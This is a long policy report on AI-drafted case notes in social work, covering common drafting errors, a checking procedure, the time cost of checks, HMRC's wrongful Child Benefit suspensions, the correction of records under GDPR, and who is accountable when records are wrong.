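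Ferguson and Leedham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describe writing as a core part of social work practice and object to treating it as a sideline. Slides from another CELCIS webinar include a warning that AI tools may weaken the skills of summarising and reflecting, because writing notes encourages deeper thought. This is plausible, but it is professional opinion, not a measured effect. The slides also cite an article whose headline describes social workers as split on the question.

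In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, however, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI tool called Care Fish to four social workers who visit older people at home in South Korea. Over two weeks, the social workers found that it brought up information they had missed during interviews. Reading a fuller draft may therefore prompt an editor to think, even though the editor may lose the prompt that comes from writing. The trial was too small to show which effect matters more.

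Neither prompt helps with things that nobody said aloud. In Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla*, the Finnish social services lecturer Katri Ylönen points out that a client who is visibly unwell and distressed may need a different response from one who seems well, even if both say the same words. The worker could describe what he sees during the visit so that the software picks it up. Ylönen says this does not always work in practice, because many interpretations take shape only afterwards. (It would also be awkward to tell a phone that Joan seems frightened of her daughter while the daughter is making the tea.)

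### Five kinds of error

The draft of Joan's assessment might contain all of these errors:

| Error | What happened at the visit | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | Nobody mentioned alcohol | "Joan denied drinking alcohol" |
| Omission | Carol said she is going into hospital in March | Nothing about it |
| Wrong speaker | Carol said, "I can't go on like this" | "Joan said she cannot go on" |
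| Changed tone | Joan said, "I get in a muddle with my tablets" | "Joan is non-compliant with medication" |
| Doubt turned into fact | Joan said, "I think I fell on Tuesday, or I dreamt it" | "Joan fell on Tuesday" |

The best-known hallucination in a British care record is a false mention of suicidal thoughts. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that a social worker found it in a draft although the client had "at no point" talked about suicide. The social worker removed it before filing. A false entry such as "Joan denied drinking alcohol" is easier to miss than one this alarming because it looks routine, and it may stop the next visitor from asking Joan about alcohol.

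Omissions can do as much harm. If the draft leaves out that Carol will be in hospital in March, the council may count on her help then, and her mother, Joan, would be alone. Drafts can also bury important information under trivial details. A researcher told the CELCIS webinar about a document that covered pets or the weather when the social worker wanted it to cover parents whose intense arguments were distressing their child.

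In a guide for its researchers, NYU warns that transcription tools can attribute words to the wrong speaker. If a tool attributed the words of Joan's carer, Carol, to Joan during Joan's assessment, Carol's exhaustion would look like suicidal thoughts in Joan. The council might then send Joan a mental health worker and give Carol no help.

Several social workers have complained that the tone of AI drafts was too formal and academic. One described the tool's way of referring to children in her care as "horrific". Some changes may follow a pattern that a reviewer could not see in a single file. Social Work Today cites a study in which some models' summaries of care records understated women's needs. Each summary might look reasonable by itself, so an agency would have to compare summaries of similar cases for men and women to detect the pattern.

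The last error in the table is the easiest to make when tidying prose, because "Joan fell on Tuesday" is shorter and clearer than what she said. But a later reader may count it as a confirmed fall. The record also loses Joan's doubt, which was useful information, since a woman who can't tell whether she fell or dreamt it may need a memory assessment.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, its study of these tools in social work. According to CASCAIDr's summary, the research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. The researchers held 39 interviews. Oliver Bruff, who worked on the study, told the CELCIS webinar that most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest with senior managers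 and experts from industry and universities. Reports that the institute spoke to 39 social workers are therefore slightly wrong.

Most users saved time. Some halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Professional Social Work Magazine quotes people who had stopped working at weekends and one who could see four times as many people a month. The gains were especially valuable to some neurodivergent staff, who had struggled with the volume of writing. But some interviewees saved no time because they checked each draft line by line.

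The checks varied just as much. Some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before they pasted the draft into the council's system. Others spent an hour, according to CASCAIDr. Bruff said there was very little agreement about what a proper check should involve. In a notice for the Probation Institute, also titled *Scribe and Prejudice*, Rowley quotes the study's finding that some social workers had seen errors that could directly lead to harm, while others were less aware of the risks. Social workers who are less aware of the risks, such as those who think the main danger is forgetting to press "record", have little reason to spend an hour checking.

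Training may narrow that gap. Some interviewees felt they had received too little training to benefit from the tools. CASCAIDr reports that the institute wants training to cover hallucinations, bias, language and consent, not just general digital skills. Dumfries and Galloway made training compulsory but left use of the tool voluntary. Of the 1,100 staff it trained, about 300 use the tool regularly. Councils can also draw on learning resources that 22 local authorities tested for the group that produced the National Workload Action Group's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*. Trainers could give new users a recording and a draft with known errors, and see which errors they find.

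Councils also disagree about when social workers may use the tools. Some ban them from assessments required by law, decisions about a person's mental capacity, and work to protect people from abuse. Others allow them in these cases if the person consents and the social worker reviews the draft. Some police forces prohibit AI recording in meetings they attend, so a social worker may be unable to use a tool there even if the council allows it.

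### What interviews can't show about frequency

The study is good evidence that serious errors occur and that some get into official files. One interviewee had seen wrong names, or talk about somebody's cat, in a child's file. But interviews can't show how often this happens.

According to Bruff, nobody reported AI errors in their own filed records, although people worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' work. Both reports may be honest, because social workers can't report errors they miss, and those who check least have the fewest to report.

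The interviews also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they don't include the total number of drafts. If 30 of the interviewees had each handled 300 drafts, they would have seen 9,000 in total. The false mention of suicidal thoughts might have been the only such error in those 9,000, or one of 50, with the other 49 unnoticed.

Councils could have measured how often the software makes errors and how often social workers catch them, but Bruff said their evaluations tended to focus on efficiency, partly because they had bought the tools to cope with a shortage of staff. To measure both rates, an evaluator would need to compare a random sample of drafts with the recordings, count the errors, and then see how many remained in the signed versions.

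### How carers react to a check

The public cares a good deal about whether someone checks AI-drafted records. Jed Meers, a legal researcher at the University of York, worked on an experiment with 1,127 carers in England. Each carer read one of three randomly assigned versions of an account of a care needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote the summary and the social worker checked it. In the third, the council used the AI summary unchecked.

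Participants rated the unchecked summary much lower on nearly every measure, including whether the process was fair and treated the applicant as a person. They rated the checked summary higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the council would have enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the applicant as a person. In written comments, most participants accepted the tools on certain conditions, mainly that someone checked the output and that people could give informed consent. A minority, more often older people, opposed any use of AI in social care.

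Meers's slides describe the third summary as unchecked, but he told the webinar that the account did not mention a check. If so, a council that checks every note without telling anyone may lose as much trust as one that checks nothing, so councils should explain their checks when they ask for consent.

The experiment measured participants' trust and did not require anyone to find errors. Participants knew that a social worker had checked the summary, but not how long the check took, so a council could win their approval with a quick skim. Green warns about this kind of false reassurance in his criticism of human oversight.

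### Measured errors in asylum summaries

The best British evidence on error rates comes from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. EIN, an information service for immigration lawyers, reports that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes a case in a small pilot between May and December 2024.

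Technical specialists checked every summary before an official used it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, according to *Asylum*, a written answer on the parliamentary website Parallel Parliament. Officials handled those cases in the usual way. Of the officials who used the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in the information.

The specialists had removed the faulty summaries from the pilot, so it could not show whether officials would have noticed the errors. The officials' lack of confidence doesn't show this either, since someone can doubt a correct summary or trust a wrong one. At a 9% error rate, 1,000 cases would produce 90 faulty summaries. If the Home Office dropped the specialist check and officials caught 40% of these (an assumed figure), the other 54 would still influence decisions. If it kept the check, it would have to subtract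 the specialists' time from the 23 minutes saved.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper from a campaign group, warns that omissions may affect outcomes in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable. It also raises the question of how the errors were spread across nationalities and languages. The spread matters because an average error rate can hide large differences between groups. If four-fifths of cases had an error rate of 5% and the rest 25%, the overall rate would be 9%.

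Accounts differ on whether the tool is now in use. According to the written answer, the Home Office had not yet rolled it out, but a legal opinion reported by EIN treats it as part of the current asylum process. The two may describe different dates. The opinion also points out that the tool gives the official new text to review, whereas an index would only direct the official to the applicant's own words.

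The 9% figure does not necessarily apply to home visits. The asylum tool started from a written transcript of a formal interview, while a social work tool has to produce its own transcript, perhaps from a room with a television on, which can add errors. But the person who checks a social work draft was usually at the visit and may remember what happened.

### What medicine can and cannot tell social work

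Doctors have used similar tools on a large scale. A study of five hospitals, described in HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026), found that a year after installation, the doctors who used them most were saving more than half an hour of work a day. The time saved doesn't show whether the notes were correct.

Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that Ontario's Auditor General found the province had approved suppliers whose AI systems produced notes with wrong, invented and incomplete information. Officials replied that doctors must review the notes and that nobody had reported harm to a patient, although about 5,000 doctors used the tools. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a doctor who misses an error can't report it and the patient may never see the note.

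Suppliers' monitoring can have the same gap. Abridge, which makes one of these tools, told reporters that it tracks clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments. Edits show only the errors that clinicians caught, so a fall in the number of edits is as ambiguous as a fall in the override rate.

Medical findings are a reasonable guide to the kinds of error a social worker should expect, because the tools work in much the same way, but they are a poor guide to how often those errors occur. A doctor can often check a dose or a test result against another record, but there may be no other record of what Joan said about her fall. A home visit may also involve several people with conflicting accounts. Bruff also noted that British health services have rules about which tools staff may use, but the tools social workers use do not necessarily meet those rules.

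The closest medical parallel is probably mental health care. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist in California, told HealthDay that he and his colleagues correct their tool's notes because it picks up emotional tone poorly. With manic patients, he said, how they speak can matter more than what they say. An AI-drafted note of a social worker's conversation with Joan can miss her tone in the same way.

### A checking procedure

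The social worker should start before he opens the draft, and on the day of the visit if possible.

1. **Note the key facts from memory.** He writes down who was there, what worried him, what each person asked for, what he saw, and what he agreed to do. For Joan this might be five lines, including the empty fridge and Carol's operation. Once he has read a fluent draft, he may find it hard to tell his own memory from the software's version.

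2. **Check high-stakes statements against the recording.** These include anything about self-harm, abuse, injuries, medication, money, mental capacity or consent, and any date or promise. He listens to the passage itself, because the transcript may be wrong too. Reassuring statements need the same check, so he searches for the moment when Joan "denied drinking alcohol" and doesn't find one.

3. **Look for omissions.** He compares the draft with his five lines, then skims the transcript from beginning to end for anything important that neither contains. He listens again wherever the sound was poor or several people were talking.

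4. **Verify speakers and quotations.** He checks every name and every "Joan said". A quotation must match the recording word for word, and any doubt the speaker expressed has to stay in.

5. **Write the professional analysis himself.** The draft may report that Joan says she cooks. Whether she is eating properly, and what should happen next, is his judgement, and he writes it without a draft in front of him.

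6. **Sign.** He records which passages he listened to and what he corrected, then approves the note. If he has not had time to check it, he leaves it marked as a draft.

To find out whether staff have checked AI-drafted notes, a manager should pick a few and ask to hear the recorded passages behind their most serious statements. A council can't enforce checking by requiring staff to edit every note, because somebody can comply by changing a comma.

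The evidence for the six steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Note the key facts | Indirect. In the tumour experiment, experts sometimes gave up correct judgements after seeing AI advice |
| Check high-stakes statements | Indirect. In the default judgment test, a tool that pointed reviewers to the relevant text made them more accurate |
| Look for omissions | Partial. Home Office specialists found incomplete summaries, but the 9% figure can't include any they missed |
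| Verify speakers and quotations | The studies above did not test this step |
| Write the analysis | Professional opinion |
| Sign | The carers' experiment tested people's trust in a checked note, not its accuracy |

None of these studies tested the whole sequence. An agency that adopts it should test it on drafts with known errors and compare the results with those of its current practice.

The procedure also depends on how long the council keeps the audio. If the council deletes the recording when the social worker signs, the social worker can check the record before signing, but nobody can repeat the check later. Legal Futures gives the example of a care case that relies on a parent's supposed suicidal thoughts. If the parent says "I didn't say that" and there is no audio, the court can't settle the dispute. A dishonest parent could also deny an accurate note, knowing that no recording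 can confirm it.

But keeping hours of audio from people's homes intrudes on their privacy, and the carers in the experiment were already uneasy about privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep the recording until the person has seen the note and had time to dispute it, and longer if court proceedings are likely. Where no recording exists, as with dictated notes, the social worker should confirm the high-stakes facts with the person before signing.

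The council should also keep the original draft and mark the final note as AI-drafted. *Scribe and Prejudice* recommends making such records clearly identifiable. *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, a public record of a tool in development for inspectors of children's homes, describes using file names and version controls to keep the AI's text separate from the inspector's. Managers in Dumfries and Galloway check that notes are personal to the family and don't look as if AI wrote them. That is a sensible standard for the writing, but notes that meet it need a label even more, because later readers might not be able to tell that AI drafted them.

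### The time a check takes

The following example assumes that a social worker writes 12 notes a week and that each would take 45 minutes to write by hand. It leaves out the time needed to explain the tool and get consent.

| Method | Minutes for each note | Minutes saved | Hours saved a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten note | 45 | – | – |
| AI draft and 2-minute check | 2 | 43 | 8.6 |
| AI draft and 20-minute check | 20 | 25 | 5 |
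| AI draft, 20-minute check and 10 minutes writing the analysis | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| AI draft and 60-minute check | 60 | −15 | −3 |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison with a handwritten note, because the original 45 minutes included time to think about the case. The 20-minute check might consist of three minutes on the key facts, eight on the recording, five on omissions, three on speakers and one on signing. It can't include listening to the whole visit, since an hour-long recording takes 30 minutes even at double speed. The last row shows how a very careful social worker can lose time by using the tool.

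The 20-minute check takes 18 minutes longer per note than the two-minute check, or about 166 extra hours over a year of 552 notes. Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error, or about 55 a year. If the two-minute check catches 20% of them and the 20-minute check catches 80%, the shorter check leaves about 44 in people's files and the longer one leaves 11. Each additional error caught would then take about five hours of a social worker's time. That time is well spent if the error would have left Joan without care in March, but not if it is a misspelt street name, so the procedure concentrates on high-stakes statements.

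These detection rates are guesses, and a council needs its own figures. Published reports of time savings rarely make clear how much checking they allow for. Dumfries and Galloway reports that its pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average. The Ministry of Justice claims that an early pilot with probation officers cut note-taking time by 75%. The same cut to a 45-minute note would leave about 11 minutes for everything, including the check.

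The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* presents the probation tool as an example of how public bodies could become more productive, and Scottish Legal News' *England* gives the case study's estimate that it could save 450,000 staff hours a year. Somebody should find out how many of those hours officers need for checking the drafts before a minister or manager reassigns the time to other work.

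Managers are already planning how to use the time that AI drafting saves. One told the Ada Lovelace researchers about wanting to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. That would raise the number of drafts from five a week to ten. At 30 minutes each, the notes would take five hours a week instead of two and a half. Parker argues that employers should protect some of the saved time for review. Dumfries and Galloway says it will not use the savings to give social workers more cases, which at least leaves time for a proper check.

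### Handwritten notes contain errors too

Supporters of the tools can fairly object that this procedure holds AI drafts to a standard that handwritten notes don't meet. A social worker who writes up Joan's visit at nine in the evening, after four others, will forget some details and may get others wrong. Mondaq's article makes the same point about doctors' own notes, which can be illegible, mistaken or incomplete. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports that parents secretly record meetings partly because they don't trust the social worker's notes.

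The objection is right that a council should compare checked AI drafts with the notes its staff would otherwise write. An error in a draft doesn't by itself show which is better. If the council keeps the recording, an AI-drafted note can even be easier to verify than a handwritten one.

A tired author is likely to leave things out of a note or misremember them, but usually knows which parts are uncertain. An AI draft can be just as fluent where it is invented as where it is right, so the editor gets no such warning. A fault in a widely used tool can also affect records in dozens of councils, rather than one author's caseload. For example, if the tool regularly makes women's needs sound milder, hundreds of careful social workers could each approve a slightly wrong note.

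A council can run a trial to compare handwritten and AI-drafted notes among its own staff. It could record 200 visits with people's consent and toss a coin after each one to decide whether the social worker writes the note by hand, without the recording, or checks an AI draft. An experienced colleague then compares every signed note with its recording and counts the serious errors and omissions. If 20 of the 100 handwritten notes and 10 of the 100 AI-drafted notes contain a serious error or omission, the tool is probably helping, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 20 percentage points.

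The colleague should keep a separate count of the things a recording can't contain, such as the cold kitchen and the yoghurt in the fridge. The handwritten notes may well do better on those.

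## Correcting a signed decision or record, and who answers for it

Even careful reviewers sometimes sign decisions and records that are wrong. By the time anyone notices, the agency may have stopped a family's money or sent a false statement about them to several other organisations. It then has to stop the process that caused the error, identify everyone affected, restore their payments or services, tell them what happened, correct every copy of the wrong information and compensate them. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had to do this in autumn 2025, after it suspended child benefit for thousands of parents who were entitled to it.

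### The check that HMRC dropped

Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive Child Benefit, but someone who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16. HMRC therefore keeps paying some families who have moved abroad. To find them, it compared its records with Home Office travel data and looked for people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the data came mainly from details passengers give before they travel. A mother who cancelled her flight because her son was ill could appear to be abroad, as could a family who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin.

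In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) tax records for evidence that each person they investigated still had a job in the UK. This cleared 527 of the 4,183 people. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible.

In May 2025, operational, analytical and policy staff decided at a workshop to move the PAYE check to the end of the process. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not yet available, and the check seemed too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk. The travel data also began to cover five years of absences instead of 12 months, so HMRC could flag a parent for time spent abroad before the child was born. HMRC noticed this change only later.

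Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 people. It told the National Audit Office that its staff, not a computer, had decided each suspension. But those staff did not have the PAYE record, which was the one most likely to show them a mistake. When HMRC later ran a simpler version of the PAYE check, it cleared 5,327 people, or 22% of the total.

Ministers gave Parliament different explanations. In an answer published by UK Parliament (2025), a minister said HMRC had "excluded" the check to streamline the process. According to another answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" it. The workshop decision fits the first account much better. An agency should find out who changed a process, and why, before explaining the result to the public.

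### From the first calls to compensation

HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, because so many claimants were phoning. Yet it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and 743 the week after. All but about 370 of these began with a suspension, so HMRC stopped payments to some 5,600 more people in that fortnight. If they resembled the rest, about 3,400 were entitled to the money. A named official should have the power to halt a process on reasonable suspicion of error, since a pause of a few days does far less harm than wrongly stopping payments on this scale.

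Stopping can be harder when officials think the law itself is unfair. SBS Hindi's *Services Australia 'knowingly breached' child support laws for six years* reports that the Ombudsman found a breach affecting at least 16,600 people, some of whom were owed up to $10,000. The Ombudsman also recommended changing the law, which had unintended consequences. An agency in this position should ask for an amendment early and follow the existing law until it gets one.

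HMRC could identify the people affected fairly easily because it had a list of everyone it had suspended, and it could run the PAYE check on all of them without waiting for complaints. But the check cannot clear self-employed parents, who don't appear in PAYE records, so HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by phone. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions faces a harder task. The Independent's *DWP’s new bank account checking powers ‘must have risk of over-reach mitigated’* reports that the department must review 200,000 cases to find 26,000 carers whom it wrongly recorded as overpaid, and that the review will take about two years. An agency can find affected cases much faster if it stores the data and the version of the rule used for each decision.

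HMRC restored payments to the 5,327 people with PAYE evidence by mid-November, without asking them for anything. It also backdated payments for people it confirmed as eligible. The National Audit Office thinks the phone route probably lowered the standard of proof, so HMRC may have restored some payments wrongly. That was still a reasonable risk, because HMRC can try to recover wrong payments, but backdating does not undo a rent payment missed during a suspension. At 2026–27 rates, a parent with two children gets £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension withholds £359.60.

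HMRC originally saw suspending payments as a way to prompt people to make contact, according to an internal document reported in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Since March 2026, it has given people at least a month to reply before suspending payments, and has put the PAYE check back at the start of the process.

HMRC also apologised and gave people four more weeks to send evidence. A correction letter should explain what went wrong, what the agency has already fixed and how to claim for losses, and it should ask the person to do as little as possible. When HMRC first asked for evidence, it asked far too much of people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries, sending them a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

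An agency should also give the public correct figures, and HMRC's kept changing. By November 2025 it had restored more than 3,600 Child Benefit cases, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. By January the figure was 17,000, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) reports that HMRC then found recording errors and revised the figure down to 13,700.

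In the latest figures, HMRC's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 people as eligible and found 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open (Marks, 2026). At least three in five of the people whose payments it suspended were therefore entitled to the money. About 1,600 of them waited until after December for HMRC to confirm this. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people affected (90%) were eligible. HMRC could have spotted the land-border problem sooner if it had compared early results by region.

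The figure of 9,300 is less certain than it looks because HMRC deemed people who did not respond to have left the country. In January, it still had 5,600 such cases open. The number recorded as ineligible rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, then fell by 300 as some people won reconsideration. Many of those who did not reply had probably moved abroad, but others may have missed the letters, as some Robodebt recipients did. HMRC could check a random sample of the non-respondents against other evidence of residence, such as school enrolment.

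Related records may still be wrong after the money is restored. A parent who is not working can get National Insurance credits, which count towards the state pension, by claiming Child Benefit for a child under 12. If HMRC wrongly ended such a claim, it should also check that the parent's credits are correct and cancel any overpayment debt that resulted.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. They were roughly one in 280 of the 14,400 people it had wrongly suspended. HMRC pointed out that complaints and compensation were both low, but people had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress. Someone who had spent October searching for bank statements might well not want to fill in another form. Paying £50 to everyone wrongly suspended would cost £720,000, or 1.2% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the exercise saved.

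### Compensation for those who ask

Australian agencies also tend to leave the first move to the person they have harmed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026), published on 31 March, covers Services Australia and the departments of Home Affairs, Finance, and Foreign Affairs and Trade. It examines three remedies that don't require a court case:

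- the Scheme for Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration (CDDA), which pays for losses from an agency's mistakes;
- act of grace payments, which the government can make in special circumstances even if it has no legal duty to pay;
- waiver, which permanently cancels a debt owed to the government.

The Ombudsman found that the agencies had sometimes been defensive, passive, secretive, inconsistent and slow in administering these remedies. They applied the law inflexibly, gave claimants too little help and did not learn from the claims they received. They also failed to correct large-scale errors on their own initiative. He thought these problems were almost certainly more widespread, and made five recommendations for changing the policy guidance.

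A claims process suits an unusual loss. Suppose an agency wrongly cancels a man's payment, and he misses his rent and is evicted. The agency can't know what he spent on storage and temporary rooms unless he tells it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Claiming compensation from us* describes how the Ombudsman's own office decides CDDA claims case by case. But if one faulty rule has cost 900 people the same four weeks' payment, the agency has their names and can work out what each lost. It should pay that amount without requiring a claim, then invite claims for any further losses.

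### How a false sentence travels

The errors in a case note are harder to trace than a missing payment because other people copy the words and change them. In the draft assessment of Joan, the 81-year-old whose daughter Carol looks after her, the software gave Joan a sentence that Carol had spoken. Suppose the social worker misses this and signs the note:

1. The case note contains "Joan said she cannot go on".
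2. He refers Joan to a mental health team and writes that she "has expressed thoughts of not wanting to live".
3. The team sends its letter to her GP, whose record now includes "suicidal ideation, reported by social services".
4. A dispute about where Joan should live reaches court. The council's report cites "a history of suicidal ideation", with the GP's record as support.
5. A new social worker prepares next year's assessment from the file and finds the same concern in four places.

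The new social worker may reasonably think that several professionals have confirmed the risk, when they have all relied on one wrongly labelled sentence. A search of the file for "cannot go on" would find only the first version. A language model summarising the file may combine all four versions into a paragraph that expresses no doubt.

The consequences can also grow at each step. The first note might lead to an unnecessary visit to Joan, but the court report could affect whether a judge lets her stay at home.

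To find the copies, the council needs a record of everyone it sent the note to and every document that relied on it. It should contact the mental health team and the GP directly, and ask them to tell anyone else they informed. If the sentence reached a court, the council's lawyers should tell the court and the other parties promptly, before anyone relies on it again.

### The right to rectification

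Article 16 of both the UK and EU GDPR gives people the right to have such errors in their personal data corrected without undue delay if they ask. The organisation must also complete incomplete data, for example by adding a statement from the person. It normally has one month to respond. Article 19 then requires it to tell everyone who received the data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

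British data protection law defines "inaccurate" as incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact. What Joan said is a matter of fact, and a recording can settle it. An entry such as "I think Joan is at risk" is an opinion. Joan can't require the social worker to change his opinion just because she disagrees, but the record should make clear whose opinion it is and what it is based on. He should also reconsider it, since it is based on something she never said.

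The council can correct the note without deleting the original sentence. The Information Commissioner's Office gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, which may need to stay in a medical record because it explains the treatment the patient received. Similarly, if the council completely erased the false sentence, nobody could later explain why a mental health nurse had visited Joan.

The council should mark the sentence as wrong, add the correct version beside it, and record who made the change, when and on what evidence. It should also stop its AI tools from using the crossed-out text, because software that extracts the words may not detect the line through them.

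### Keeping the evidence of a mistake

A person who disputes a note needs the recording or the first draft, but data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than necessary. A recording from Joan's kitchen may also include details of Carol's health, a neighbour's divorce and an hour of ordinary conversation.

Article 18 gives people some help in preserving evidence. They can ask an organisation to restrict its use of their data while it checks a disputed fact, and to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. These rights are useless once the recording has been deleted, so the council should send Joan the deletion date with the note and suspend the deletion if she disputes anything.

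The first draft raises fewer privacy problems than the audio because it leaves out most of the conversation. It can also show where an error began. If the software's draft already attributed Carol's words to Joan, the social worker failed to notice the mistake, but if the draft had the right speaker, he introduced the mistake himself. However, the draft can't prove what anyone said.

Under California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, a finished AI-assisted police report must identify the program used and disclose that AI wrote all or part of the text. The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail identifying who used the software and any video or audio it drew on.

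The law addressed an existing gap in police records. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported that Draft One, a well-known tool for drafting police reports, did not save its original drafts. A defence lawyer could therefore see what an officer had signed but not which words the software had supplied.

Social services could adopt the same rule for drafts, but they would need their own rule for audio. The California law requires the agency to identify the footage behind a report, but leaves it to other rules to set how long that footage is kept.

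### Who is exposed when the record is wrong

The practitioner who signed is the easiest person to identify. The Ada Lovelace Institute has warned that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccuracies introduced by AI tools, Professional Social Work Magazine reports. The main risks are discipline by the employer and action by the regulator, which can restrict a social worker's right to practise. A harmed client is more likely to sue the employer, which is usually liable for negligence by staff in the course of their work.

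A manager who approves the note, or allows only two minutes to check it, may also face discipline. Managers who are registered social workers have their own professional duties. But a manager's part in an error is harder to see, because no signature records who set an unrealistic caseload.

The public body carries most of the formal liability. It decides why and how to use people's data, so it answers to the data protection regulator and may have to compensate people for distress as well as financial loss. Courts can also quash its decisions. Negligence claims about social work are less certain, since British courts have limited when a council owes a duty of care.

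The supplier is the least directly answerable to Joan. If it processes data solely on the council's instructions, it is generally liable to her under data protection law only if it breaks its own duties or ignores those instructions. Its responsibility for a bad summary depends mainly on its contract with the council. A new EU directive will treat software put on the market after 9 December 2026 as a product for liability purposes. But it covers harm such as injury and property damage, so it would rarely help someone who lost a benefit payment because of a false sentence.

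Regulators have so far relied mostly on general professional duties. Social Work England's standards require social workers to keep clear, accurate and up-to-date records and to document how they reach decisions, with no exception for software-written text. The Scottish regulator's code also requires accurate records, and a companion code for employers covers training and supervision. In 2025 the British Association of Social Workers, the profession's membership body, issued guidance on generative AI that similarly makes practitioners responsible for checking what the tools produce.

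The headline of Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) adds "despite lack of training and guidance". Without guidance, a social worker can know she is responsible for a note but not whether her regulator would expect her to spend two minutes or an hour checking it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators, councils and professional bodies to produce guidance with clear accountability structures. A minimum check for high-stakes statements would be a good start.

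### ChatGPT in a child protection report

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, a privacy regulator in Australia, examined a more serious case in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The worker had used ChatGPT while drafting a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences that did not involve the child.

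The report mentioned a doll that the father had used for sexual purposes. It presented the doll as one of the parents' strengths, evidence that they supported the child's development with "age-appropriate toys". The phrase sounds harmless, so a reader who did not know the case could easily miss that the doll was evidence of risk. The Commissioner found that the error did not change the outcome for the child, but it could have led the court to underestimate the danger.

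The worker had also entered personal and sensitive information into ChatGPT, and so disclosed it to OpenAI, the American company that runs the service. The department looked for other cases and found signs that staff in the same work unit might have used ChatGPT in about 100 cases over a year. Almost 900 of the department's employees, or nearly 13%, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023.

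The Commissioner held the department responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to keep the information accurate and secure. The department had general policies on technology and privacy, but had not given staff specific rules or training on generative AI. He ordered it to block a list of generative AI tools and to tell child protection staff not to use such tools. This division of responsibility was fair because, although the worker made a serious mistake, 900 people at the department had visited the site, so it could not treat the problem as one person's lapse.

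Blocking the tools does more to prevent leaks of information than to prevent euphemisms like the one about the doll, which an approved, secure tool could also produce. To catch them, a reviewer has to check the report's positive statements, as well as its allegations, against the facts in the file.

### An assurance review with false references

A similar failure occurred in an outside review of automated decisions. In late 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the benefit compliance system behind the unlawful cancellations. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), dated 18 June, cited works that did not exist. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the false citations. Deloitte reissued the statement on 26 September.

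The two versions differ in several of their early references:

| Subject | June version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Research on welfare and automation | A book about Centrelink attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford | The book is gone |
| An article by Terry Carney | *Monash University Law Review* | *UNSW Law Journal Forum* |
| Sections of the Act on the framework | 42UC–42UO | 41AC–42Z |
| A Senate report on employment services | Community Affairs committee | Education and Employment committee |
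| Pages in a book by John Braithwaite | 96–102 | 88–94 |

A reader who followed the section numbers in the June version would not have reached section 42AF(2), the power used for the unlawful cancellations, even though some of these look like small slips. The September version also adds several academic works, including Green's criticism of policies that rely on human oversight.

Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This may be right, because the review also used interviews, departmental documents and an examination of the software, and the main statistics in the opening pages are the same in both versions. But the September version cites a web page dated 22 August 2025 while describing the work as complete on 18 June. This is probably harmless, since the June version cited an earlier edition of the same data, but it means readers can't use the new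 footnotes to tell what the reviewers had read when they reached their conclusions.

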